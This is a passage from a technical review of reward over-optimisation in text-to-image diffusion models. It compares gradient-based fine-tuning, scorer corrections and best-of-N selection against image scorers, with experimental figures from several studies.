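DRaFT-50 follows the true derivative of the score with respect to the weights, yet it gained the least. One reason is that the gradient explodes as K grows. If each step enlarges a disturbance by 10%, 50 steps enlarge it 117-fold. Tight clipping helped DRaFT-50 considerably but did not close the gap. Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the longer ones, and found them nearly perpendicular for K above 30. An optimiser can therefore raise the score quickly while following a direction far from that of the true derivative. All these methods share the first factor, ∂r/∂x₀. If access to the gradient causes exploitation, it presumably does so through that factor.

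Truncating the gradient to the last sampling steps also changes what the network does at earlier steps, because it uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the weights from truncated training only for the end of the sampling run, the images changed substantially only once those weights covered at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

### How much of the gain is real

Clark and colleagues' methods reached high scores on the LAION aesthetic predictor more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, the policy-gradient method, but their runs collapsed to nearly identical pictures. With a reward for images that are hard to compress, over-optimisation filled the pictures with high-frequency texture and destroyed much of their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

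The HPSv2 scores look suspicious too. The best of the other generators that Clark and colleagues list, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, scores 0.279, only 0.009 more than Stable Diffusion 1.4. DRaFT-LV gained 0.084, about nine times as much, and it is hard to believe that the pictures improved in proportion. A rough check is to train on one scorer and measure with another. DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore reached 0.287 on HPSv2, a gain of 0.017, which is about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2. Some of the remaining four-fifths may reflect real preferences that HPSv2 captures and PickScore does not, so this doesn't measure exploitation exactly, but it suggests that much of the gain is specific to HPSv2.

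Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same scorer but found that longer gradients helped, whereas Clark and colleagues had found that they hurt. On Prabhudesai and colleagues' version of the scale, which appears to be ten times as large, AlignProp reached 3.30, a fixed K of 10 reached 3.14, and K = 1 reached 2.91. The runs may have stopped at different stages of training, since Clark and colleagues took K = 1 to the equivalent of 3.47. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated all 50 steps every time, the model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. Clark and colleagues' full-chain model was instead the slowest to raise its score. The two groups thus saw nearly opposite failures from the same gradient, so details such as learning rate and clipping evidently matter a lot.

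They also asked people to compare images from models trained on HPSv2. Raters preferred AlignProp to DDPO for image quality in 82% of 500 responses, and for match to the prompt in 64%. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the gradient view, because raters preferred the method that differentiates the scorer. AlignProp had also optimised much harder. DDPO had raised the score only from 2.74 to 2.87 on the training prompts, and needed about 23 hours to reach 2.8, which AlignProp reached in 48 minutes. A gradient method can therefore raise the score considerably before people start to dislike the results. Prabhudesai and colleagues nevertheless warn that AlignProp may over-optimise an imperfect scorer.

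Clark and colleagues' experiment with the cat-textured mice is the closest thing to a deliberate adversarial attack. They fine-tuned the generator, with bears and dogs as well as mice, to fool a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection. They concluded that the classifier relies too much on texture, which earlier research had already shown by other means. So differentiating through a network can find its weaknesses. But the changes were easy to see, unlike those made by the usual attack on a classifier. Changing a generator's weights seems to rule out many of the finely tuned pixel patterns that a direct attack on one image would use. Exploits found this way may well be fewer and easier to notice than the comparison with adversarial attacks implies.

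*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes the problems with direct backpropagation to applying the same reward to all the denoising steps, although early and late steps do different work. On this account, repeatedly optimising that reward over consecutive steps lets the model find shortcuts, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. The rapid collapse of full backpropagation in Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments fits this account. DRaFT-1 fits it less well, because only one step contributes to its gradient, yet Clark and colleagues' DRaFT-1 models still lost diversity and photorealism when they overfitted to HPSv2 and PickScore.

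Exploitation does not require access to the scorer's gradient. Hong and colleagues cited Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, but their own runs used reinforcement learning, which uses only the value of the score, and all of them produced broken objects. In the run against a preference scorer, measured quality began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. The hypothesis can therefore only be that the gradient makes exploitation faster, or worse at a given distance.

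### Flattening the scorer

Kim and Sim tried to change the gradient while leaving the scorer's weights alone. They start from the idea that a scorer is least trustworthy where its score is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image can lower it a great deal. Their measure of sharpness is the average of

r(x) − min r(x + δ), taken over all changes δ shorter than ρ

Finding the exact minimum would take a lot of computation, so they take one step of length ρ against the scorer's gradient and record how far the score falls. For small ρ, the fall is about ρ times the length of the gradient.

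To test the idea, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2 with DRaFT-K and tracked the sharpness and two held-out scorers during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are strong, but they are weak evidence of causation because anything else that grew steadily while the images got worse would correlate with the held-out scores in the same way. The distance from the base model very probably grew like this too.

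RSA-FT replaces the score with the lowest score in the neighbourhood. Each training step generates an image and uses the scorer's gradient to find a small change to the image that lowers the score. It then finds a small change to the generator's weights that also lowers the score. This second change is an idea from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well. With both changes in place, RSA-FT computes the gradient again and applies it to the original weights. The generator thus learns to produce images that still score well after a small change in the direction that lowers the score most.

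In the linear example, the scorer is equally steep everywhere, so taking the lowest score in each image's neighbourhood subtracts the same amount from every image and leaves the gradient unchanged. The 12.8-deviation move would still raise the score by the same amount. On a curved scorer, taking the lowest score acts approximately as a penalty on the length of the gradient and discourages moves towards places where the score gets steeper. RSA-FT can therefore protect against isolated peaks in the score, but hardly at all against a broad, steady slope in a bad direction, such as a general preference for saturated colour.

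Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing methods, all training on HPSv2. One of them, DRTune, computes gradients for only one denoising step in ten and, like ReFL, scores a one-step prediction. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, with PickScore held out:

| Method | HPSv2.1, plain | HPSv2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, plain | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
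| No fine-tuning | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

The effect is clearest with AlignProp. Without RSA-FT, it raised HPSv2.1 a little but lowered PickScore, a held-out scorer, below that of the untuned model, which is a sign of exploitation. With RSA-FT both scores rose, and ImageReward went from 0.03 to 0.53. The gains for ReFL and DRTune were much smaller. (For DRTune with RSA-FT, Kim and Sim's main results give an ImageReward score of 1.452, but their text and ablation give 0.903, which is far more plausible.) Both methods gained more from RSA-FT on SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion, where ReFL's PickScore rose from 22.66 to 23.08. The effect on PickScore was small on Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL alone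 lowered it from 22.40 to 22.37 and RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41. A comparison by 17 human raters also favoured RSA-FT, though Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

These experiments change only the gradient, keeping the base model and the trained scorer the same. RSA-FT raised both the optimised score and the held-out ones, by a wide margin for AlignProp, which suggests that the local shape of the gradient matters. A method that only removed false gains would probably have lowered the optimised score or slowed its rise. Part of the benefit may come from steadier training, since plain AlignProp was learning badly and had gained less than 1.4 points on HPSv2.1.

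The ablation, in which Kim and Sim tried each disturbance alone, suggests the same conclusion. If weak directions in the scorer were the main problem, disturbing the image should produce most of the improvement, since that acts on the scorer directly. For AlignProp, disturbing only the weights gave a slightly higher PickScore than disturbing only the image, 21.43 compared with 21.22. For DRTune, either disturbance alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83, although Kim and Sim write that each one consistently improves all the scores.

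RSA-FT might also work by keeping the model closer to the base model, as the distance view suggests. Kim and Sim measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using features from a neural network. Adding RSA-FT reduced the distance from the base model's images from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it from 89 to 93 for DRTune. Held-out scores improved for both, though only slightly for DRTune. This is some evidence that distance is not the whole explanation, though FID is a poor substitute for KL. By KID, a similar measure, plain ReFL is further from the base model than plain DRTune, which reverses the order given by FID.

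The gradient view is harder to separate from the view that the scorer's errors decide. Sharpness is a property of the scorer, and taking the lowest score in a neighbourhood in effect gives the generator a different scorer to optimise. Clark and colleagues, whose method depends entirely on the scorer's gradient, also regard reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer. Kim and Sim suggest combining flattened scores with policy-gradient training but leave this for future work. If flattening helped there as much as it helped AlignProp, the benefit could hardly come from protecting the generator against the scorer's gradient, because policy-gradient training never uses that gradient.

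## The view that the scorer's errors decide

On the third view, exploitation depends mostly on which images the scorer ranks highest. Any sufficiently strong optimiser, with or without the scorer's gradient, ends up producing those images. Strong optimisation does little harm beyond making the outputs alike if the top-ranked images are good, but if they are oversaturated or broken, a weaker optimiser only takes longer to produce them.

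A short calculation shows how much a good scorer could guarantee. Suppose image x has true quality v(x), on the same scale as its score r(x), and the two never differ by more than δ. Let a be the top-scoring image and b the best one. Then

v(a) ≥ r(a) − δ ≥ r(b) − δ ≥ v(b) − 2δ

The top-scoring image is therefore within 2δ of the best possible one, whatever the optimiser and however long it runs. But δ is the scorer's largest error on any image a generator could produce, including images unlike any that people have compared. Published accuracy figures for scorers are averages over ordinary images, so they put hardly any limit on δ.

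### The inevitability argument

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proves that maximising the mean score, with no penalty, leads to a single image per prompt. The mean score Σₓ p(x) r(x) is an average, so it cannot exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only if p gives lower-scoring images zero probability. If only one image has the highest score, the optimal generator always produces that image. The proof doesn't depend on the algorithm, so it covers policy gradients as well as direct backpropagation.

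The paper calls this loss of variety reward hacking, and concludes that the objective causes it, not deficiencies in the scorer. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, blame the scorer. The disagreement is partly about words. A scorer that rated every image perfectly would still lead to one image, though an excellent one. The proof therefore establishes how many images remain, but their quality depends on the scorer's errors.

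One assumption is that few images tie for the top score, which can easily be false when the scorer is a detector. If half of the base model's images pass the detector's check, those images all tie for the top score, and an optimal generator can keep producing all of them, with their full variety.

The proof also lets p be any distribution, whereas a real generator has limited capacity. This limit offers little protection against collapse, because a denoising network only has to learn to predict the same clean image from whatever noise it receives. Clark and colleagues saw collapse in models where they trained only small LoRA matrices, with an inner dimension of 8. Capacity probably matters more for which image the generator collapses to. A generator may be unable to produce a finely tuned pixel pattern even if that pattern scores highest, so two generators trained on the same scorer can collapse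 to different images.

A more serious gap is that training is finite. Suppose the earlier example of paintings (a tenth of the base model's images, scoring 7) and photographs (scoring 5) also includes an exploit that scores 10 but appears once in a million images. Each step of idealised training multiplies each image's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so after a total strength s the probabilities are proportional to q(x) exp(s r(x)). This is the reweighted distribution of the distance view, with β = 1/s. At s = 2.5 the generator produces 93% paintings and under 2% exploits. At s = 5 it produces 97% exploits. But if the exploit appeared once in a trillion images, it would still be negligible at s = 5 and would overtake the paintings only at about s = 8.4. In this example, the scorer alone determines where training eventually ends up, but what a run produces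 before then also depends on how common the exploit was in the base model.

### Why dropout in the scorer did not help

Clark and colleagues' 95% dropout disabled a different random set of the scorer's units at each evaluation. The idea was reasonable, since an exploit that relies on a few units should fail when those units are off. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* offers an explanation of why the models collapsed anyway. Write r_u(x) for the score with the set u disabled. Because the choice of u doesn't depend on the image, the objective is

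mean over x and u of r_u(x) = mean over x of r̃(x), where r̃(x) = mean over u of r_u(x)

Dropout thus replaces r with another fixed scorer, r̃, which has its own top-scoring image. The explanation accounts for the collapse but does not show whether the top image under r̃ is better than the one under r.

An average of several scorers, or the lowest score in an image's neighbourhood, is also a fixed function of the image, so it can change which image scores highest but cannot preserve variety. Preserving variety requires either an objective that depends on the whole distribution, such as one with a KL penalty, or a change to sampling. The paper's Annealed Importance Guidance changes sampling by relying on the base model for the early denoising steps.

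### One generator, several scorers

If the outcome depends on the scorer, changing the scorer but not the method should change the outcome. Clark and colleagues used the same method and the same 45 animal prompts to train on the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, and the resulting pictures looked quite different. Hong and colleagues compared scorers more systematically, using reinforcement learning. Their generator, Janus-Pro, produces an image as a sequence of tokens rather than by diffusion. The four rewards were HPS, the detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS together with the detector.

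Each reward biased the images in its own way. Training on HPS first gave vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated, unrealistic images with objects in the wrong places. HPS and the LAION score rose while the measures of prompt match fell. Training on the detector or on ORM gave simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The prompt-match scores rose, while HPS, the LAION score and a measure of image quality fell. The combined reward produced steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. Scores from three held-out scorers, including PickScore, did not rise consistently in any run.

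The collapse soon after step 1,200 under HPS is harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues do not plot the metrics beyond that step. If the HPS score also collapsed, the run had become unstable, which is a different failure from exploitation, where the optimised score keeps rising.

Hong and colleagues attribute the broken objects, which appeared in every run, to a blind spot that the scorers share. The full results of their test on 202 pairs of clean and faulty images give a more detailed picture. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

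| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (VLM) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
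| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The low accuracies have different causes. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when the scores differed, they favoured the clean image about three times out of four. HPS almost never tied, and its 108 to 94 split could easily be due to chance. Only MANIQA and the LAION predictor clearly favoured the faulty images, and none of the scorers used in training did so on average.

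This weakens the claim that the scorers' errors caused the broken objects. A scorer that ignores a fault does not reward it, so something else must produce the fault. That could be damage to the generator as training moves it away from the base model, which would fit the distance view. But averages can hide errors on particular images. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the faulty image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227, while ORM gave them 1.00 and 0.60. An optimiser that found images like the faulty one would score higher by producing more of them.

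### Adding a penalty for broken objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It uses an off-the-shelf VLM with 7 billion parameters to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]. They did not train the VLM, but tuned its instruction automatically. The procedure collects images that the current instruction gets wrong, uses a language model to diagnose the errors and rewrite the instruction, and keeps the versions that best predict human labels. About 200 labelled examples were enough. The final instruction names lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. If the 202 test pairs overlap with the examples used for tuning, the 80% is too favourable.

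They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to T2I-R1, an earlier recipe that combines four scorers. GPT-4o, another VLM, graded the realism of the results on a benchmark called WISE:

| Reward in training | Janus-Pro 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | Janus-Pro 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
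| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. A second benchmark, with two fine-tuned language models as judges, also showed gains at the 1B size, though they were smaller. Since the training algorithm stayed the same, this is the best evidence in these experiments that errors in the scorer matter. However, ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are both VLMs assessing realism, so they may share mistakes. Adding a term to the reward also reduces the relative weight of the others. When ArtifactReward was added to HPS, the 7B model's aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, as one would expect if training had optimised HPS less strongly. Lowering the weight of HPS without adding anything would have tested this explanation.

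Even without ArtifactReward, every reward made the 1B model's images more realistic in GPT-4o's grading, despite the broken objects. HPS alone and the detector alone each made the 7B model's images less realistic. Using both made them slightly more realistic than the untrained 7B model's, which suggests that the two rewards' errors partly cancel.

### One correction under three optimisers

Kim and colleagues come closer to testing whether a better scorer helps regardless of the optimiser. Their correction, TextNorm, compares an image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else. For "a photo of two dogs" these might include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". With x₀ as the prompt, x₁ to x_m as the alternatives, y as the image and τ as a positive constant, the new score is

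exp[r(x₀, y)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[r(xⱼ, y)/τ], with j running from 0 to m

Suppose there are three alternatives and τ = 1. An image that scores 2 for all four prompts gets 0.25, because its scores do not distinguish its own prompt from the alternatives. An image that scores 1 for its own prompt and −1 for the others gets 0.71, although its original score was lower. Simple rules can generate the alternatives for simple prompts, and a language model writes the rest.

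Kim and colleagues also combined two scorers, ImageReward and PickScore, in TextNorm. For some prompts they averaged the two normalised scores. For the others they also subtracted a multiple of the variance between them, so that an image lost points when the scorers disagreed. To measure the benefit, they collected human verdicts on whether 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched their prompts, and computed how often a scorer ranked a matching image above a mismatched one. For PickScore alone, the figure was 76.4%. Normalising over random prompts lowered it to 64.1%, while normalising over suitable alternative prompts raised it to 78.0%. Adding the second scorer raised it further to 82.2%, so most of the gain came from the ensemble.

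They then used the corrected score with best-of-N, with supervised training on high-scoring images, and with DDPO. Under all three, human raters judged that the images matched their prompts better than images produced using ImageReward or PickScore. In best-of-N, with N from 16 to 256, TextNorm won two to three times as many of these comparisons as it lost, with little or no loss of image quality. The gain in prompt match was largest under DDPO. Correcting the scorer therefore helped regardless of the optimiser, at least for the property that the correction targets. The prompts came from the same benchmark that Kim and colleagues used to tune TextNorm, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other prompts.

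However, the correction did not protect image quality under DDPO. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the annotators whose verdicts they used for tuning had mainly considered prompt match. Another possible reason is that the formula cancels out anything that raises an image's score by the same amount for every prompt. This removes the incentive for exploits such as saturated colour, if they raise all the scores equally, but it removes the incentive for realism in the same way. A strong optimiser can then let quality decline without losing any score. The scorer view can explain why quality was at risk, but not why the damage was greater under DDPO, which used the same corrected score.

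### Ceilings that differ between prompts

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes two causes of reward hacking. One is that prompts have different ceilings. For each prompt there is a highest score that an acceptable image can reach, and the paper argues that training towards one global target pushes some prompts past their ceilings. Its formal version uses the loss

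L(x) = C − Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(x)

where Rₖ is the k-th scorer, wₖ its weight and C the global target. But C is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient, and training with C = 1 or C = 1,000 makes exactly the same updates. The target as such cannot cause anything. What remains of the argument is that the loss never tells the optimiser to stop, although for each prompt there is a score above which, by definition, only unacceptable images remain.

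The remedy does supply a stopping point. Before training, the base model generates 50 images per prompt, and the method keeps the Pareto frontier, which consists of the images that no other image outscores on one scorer without scoring lower on another. Optimal transport then pairs generated images with frontier images so that the total squared distance between their scores is small, and training reduces that distance. With only one scorer, the target would be the best of 50 base images, a selection whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 2.9 nats by the earlier formula. The method therefore also limits the strength of optimisation in this phase, so its success is not evidence for the scorer view alone.

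The other proposed cause is weak scorers. On two sets of human comparisons, CLIP predicted 60% of choices, HPS 73%, and both ICT (a newer measure of prompt match) and HP (a newer preference scorer) 88%. ICT and HP come from the same earlier work as one of the two sets, which may inflate their scores. The paper trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo by direct backpropagation on all four. GPT-4o inspected images every 100 steps and removed any scorer whose characteristic damage appeared. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, while ICT and HP showed no damage up to step 800. The two most accurate scorers lasted longest, as the paper predicts. But HPS failed well before CLIP, which is much less accurate, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of how soon a scorer fails.

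Each scorer produced a recognisable kind of damage. Training on CLIP gave pixelated textures, HPS gave oversaturation and vertical stripes, HP gave artefacts along edges, and ICT gave overly smooth images that lacked depth. For any one scorer, the damage looked much the same across several training schemes, as the third view predicts. The evidence would be stronger if the schemes had included best-of-N or policy gradients, but all of them used the scorer's gradient. Even the two accurate scorers had a characteristic form of collapse, though ICT's was the mildest.

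After 400 steps of a further run on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. With ICT as the only held-out scorer, the run would have looked like a clear improvement, because CLIP and ICT both measure prompt match. A held-out scorer is of little use as a check if it rewards the same thing as the training scorer.

### Scorer quality depends on the pressure

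These results make it hard to judge a scorer without specifying how strongly a method will optimise against it. HPS improved the realism of a weak generator but made a stronger one from the same family less realistic. TextNorm maintained image quality under supervised training but not under DDPO.

Best-of-N allows a precise version of this objection. It makes no image more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the average size of the scorer's error on the chosen images is at most N times the average on the base model's images. Suppose that good and bad images differ by 1 in score and that the scorer's average error on base images is 0.02. With N = 16, the average error on chosen images is at most 0.32, which leaves room for real improvement. With N = 1,024, the limit is above 20, far more than the difference between good and bad images, so it guarantees nothing. Training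 without a penalty has no such limit.

Defenders of the scorer view can point out that δ, the largest error on any image, is a measure of quality that doesn't depend on pressure, but nobody can measure it. If an exploit appears once in a million images, a test on 100,000 pairs would probably not include it. A scorer whose only error was to overrate that exploit would therefore do much better on the test than one that makes frequent small mistakes, but it could be a much worse choice for a long training run.

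## Whether choosing among samples avoids exploitation

Best-of-N returns only pictures that the base model has already drawn, so it may seem unable to exploit a scorer. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a careful version of this argument in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. They contrast selection with the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw in fine-tuning, and say that selected images stay within the model's learned distribution but shift towards what the scorer favours.

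Choosing among samples protects against adversarial images that the base model almost never draws, because best-of-N makes no image more than N times as likely. It doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes. If a prompt asks for three dogs and the base model often draws four, a scorer that counts badly will keep choosing the wrong images.

Suppose that 10% of the base model's images for some prompt are correct, 5% are wrong in a way the picker misses, and 85% are wrong in a way it detects. If missed mistakes score the same as correct images, best-of-16 returns a correct image 62% of the time and a missed mistake 31% of the time. More samples then help a little, up to a limit of 67% correct. If missed mistakes instead score slightly higher than correct images, best-of-N returns a correct image only when the N draws include at least one correct image and no missed mistakes. The probability of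 this is 0.95^N − 0.85^N, which peaks at 40% for N = 10 and falls below 4% at N = 64, while the picker's score keeps rising. This is exploitation in the full sense, even though only 5% of the base model's images cause it.

### Sixteen base images against one fine-tuned image

To find out how often pickers miss mistakes, Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which was tuned with reinforcement learning to satisfy the GenEval detector. The comparison used 398 new prompts that follow GenEval's templates. Of these, 258 are harder combinations of objects that the detector can recognise, and 140 use everyday objects that it can't.

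The main picker is a VLM with 8 billion parameters. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. An image counts as correct only if two judges both pass it. One is a VLM from another family, which is given separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other applies GenEval's rules to the output of a different detector. Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the budget of 16 images and the main test before generating any test image.

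| Images drawn and picker | Correct |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, PickScore | 46.5% |
| Best of 16 base images, CLIP | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 base images, VLM picker | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect picker | 75.6% |
| One fine-tuned image | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 fine-tuned images, VLM picker | 77.8% |

The perfect picker uses the judges' verdicts, so it succeeds whenever at least one of the 16 images is correct. Its success rate is 16.8 percentage points higher than the VLM picker's, which is the share of cases where a correct image was available but the VLM picker chose a wrong one. For PickScore the figure is 29.1%. Drawing more images hardly helps, since best-of-32 with the VLM picker reaches only 60.3%.

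Bhatnagar defines the "exchange rate" as the number of base images needed to match one fine-tuned image. With the perfect picker, it is 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). None of the practical pickers in the table matched one fine-tuned image with up to 32 base images.

PickScore's poor result is not surprising. In further tests by Su and colleagues, where guessing again gives 50%, it scored 51% and 52% on two tests of spatial relations, and 53% and 74% on two of counting. Su and colleagues then trained a scorer on human preferences together with pairs that share one image but have different descriptions. On GenEval, this scorer beat the others by an average of 4.0% in best-of-N and 5.5% in reinforcement learning.

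### Mistakes that a second model also overlooks

Three people, none of them the study's author, made 6,371 labels without being told which model had drawn an image. In the first of three checks, they judged two images per prompt: the VLM picker's choice from 16 base images and one random fine-tuned image. They found 70.4% of the chosen base images correct and 75.9% of the fine-tuned ones. Bhatnagar then compared several automatic judges with people on the same 796 images. In the table, a negative gap means that best-of-16 did worse than one fine-tuned image:

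| Judge | Gap in points | Correct images passed: best-of-16 / fine-tuned | Wrong images passed: best-of-16 / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector judge | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| VLM judge | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| VLM from another family | −3.8 | 86.4% / 92.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |
| VLM four times as large | −1.5 | 90.7% / 94.4% | 33.1% / 14.6% |

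The last column, which matters most for exploitation, shows that the VLM judge passed 34.7% (41 of 118) of the wrong images chosen by the VLM picker, but only 18.8% (18 of 96) of the wrong fine-tuned images. Bhatnagar attributes this gap to each wrong choice having already outscored 15 other images on a VLM's scale, which filtered out the mistakes that VLMs usually detect, and to the judge missing many of the same mistakes as the picker. In a second check, with a new random draw of images, the judge passed 40.9% of the wrong choices and 6.7% of the wrong fine-tuned images. Raising the judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 lowered these figures only to 40.0% and 5.6%.

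The two models make different kinds of mistake, and some kinds may be harder for any VLM to detect, whether or not the image was selected, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of selection. Comparing the wrong images that were selected with wrong base images drawn at random would isolate it better.

The detector judge erred in the other direction, missing a larger share of the correct base images than of the correct fine-tuned ones. The difference was about 21 points on prompts that specify colours and 5 on other prompts. The judge uses the same CLIP colour classifier as the training reward, but when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere, the difference on colour prompts was still 21 points in the first check and 13 in the second. Fine-tuning may have taught the generator to draw colours that such classifiers recognise easily, though Bhatnagar did not test that.

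The choice of judge can therefore reverse the comparison. In the second check, best-of-16 was behind by 6.5 points when people judged it and by 10.3 with the detector judge, but ahead by 3.5 with the VLM judge.

### When the base model has no correct image to offer

Almost all of the gap people found comes from the 79 prompts that specify a position, such as one object left of another. On these, one fine-tuned image beat best-of-16 by 37 points in the first check. On the other 319 prompts, best-of-16 was 2 points ahead, a difference well within what chance could produce. On prompts with two counted objects, such as three books and four bottles, best-of-16 was 18 points ahead.

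Choosing better among samples cannot do much for prompts that specify a position. A person who looked through up to 8 images from the base model found a correct one for 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. For prompts without a position, 3 base images were enough to match one fine-tuned image. The person judged the base images for each prompt one after another, which Bhatnagar thinks may have favoured the base model, so the true gap on positions could be wider.

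Some prompts seem nearly out of the base model's reach. Within 128 tries, both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts, the fine-tuned model alone solved 20, the base model alone solved 3, and neither solved the remaining 13. Bhatnagar gave the base model 1,024 tries at the 20, and it solved 10. Eight of the 10 it still failed combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. Best-of-N chooses only among the images sampled, so it tends to miss rare successes as well as rare exploits.

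Such prompts are a particular problem for systems that keep generating images until one passes a check. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, using the generator FLUX.1-dev and prompts from GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. They set a pass threshold on single images, aiming for an average error of at most 0.30 among those that passed, with error measured by a second VLM. On the test prompts, this error was 0.211 for single images, but 0.310 when a system with the same threshold drew up to 16 images and released the first to pass.

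Nearly all of the increase came from a change in the mix of prompts. An image for a hard prompt rarely passes, but with 16 chances one often does, so hard prompts make up more of the released images. This added 0.108 to the error, while the choice of image within each prompt lowered it by only 0.009. For best-of-16, which releases the highest-scoring image if it passes, the choice within prompts lowered the error by 0.094, almost cancelling the effect of the mix. On these figures, picking the best image helps, but the picker and the judge are successive generations of the same VLM, and Bhatnagar's results suggest that such a judge fails to detect many of the picker's mistakes.

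Yin and colleagues also constructed an extreme case in which every image is wrong for 70% of prompts and every image is right for the rest. The picker's score is the true error plus random noise. When the threshold is set so that 30% of passing images are wrong, 64% of the images released by best-of-256 are wrong, because with enough draws almost every prompt that produces only wrong images yields one that passes.

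The proposed remedy is to set the threshold using the images that the whole search releases. With 16 draws and the first passing image released, this lowered the error from 0.310 to 0.162, but the share of prompts that got an image also fell from 57% to 44%. In a human audit, the share of released images with at least one failed or uncertain requirement fell from 38% to 28%.

### Searches that overfit their scorer

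Ma and colleagues called it "verifier hacking" when a search overfits the scorer guiding it. They first saw this with a generator that draws a requested ImageNet class. They sampled many starting noises and kept the images that a CLIP or DINO classifier assigned most confidently to that class. With more samples, the images became easier to recognise but less varied, and eventually approached mode collapse. Selection alone can therefore cause diversity to collapse, even when the base model could draw every selected image.

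In text-to-image generation the damage was milder. Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev with a search budget equal to about 96 images per prompt, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general VLM, graded the results out of 100:

| Picker | LAION score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| LAION predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
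| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing by the LAION score lowered the CLIP score, and choosing by CLIP lowered the LAION score, but each fell by only 2% to 3%. Gemini's grade rose whichever scorer was used. This seems more like a trade-off between aesthetics and prompt match than exploitation, at least at this budget. On a benchmark of prompt match, choosing by the LAION score from about 64 images lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583 but raised the spatial relations score from 0.243 to 0.259.

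Ma and colleagues expected less overfitting from local searches, which start from one or a few noise samples and repeatedly try small variations on the best so far. On ImageNet, these searches did preserve more variety. On FLUX.1-dev, a local search guided by the LAION predictor reached a LAION score of 6.33, slightly below best-of-N, with the same CLIP score and a slightly lower grade. The local search seems to have optimised less strongly there without being any safer.

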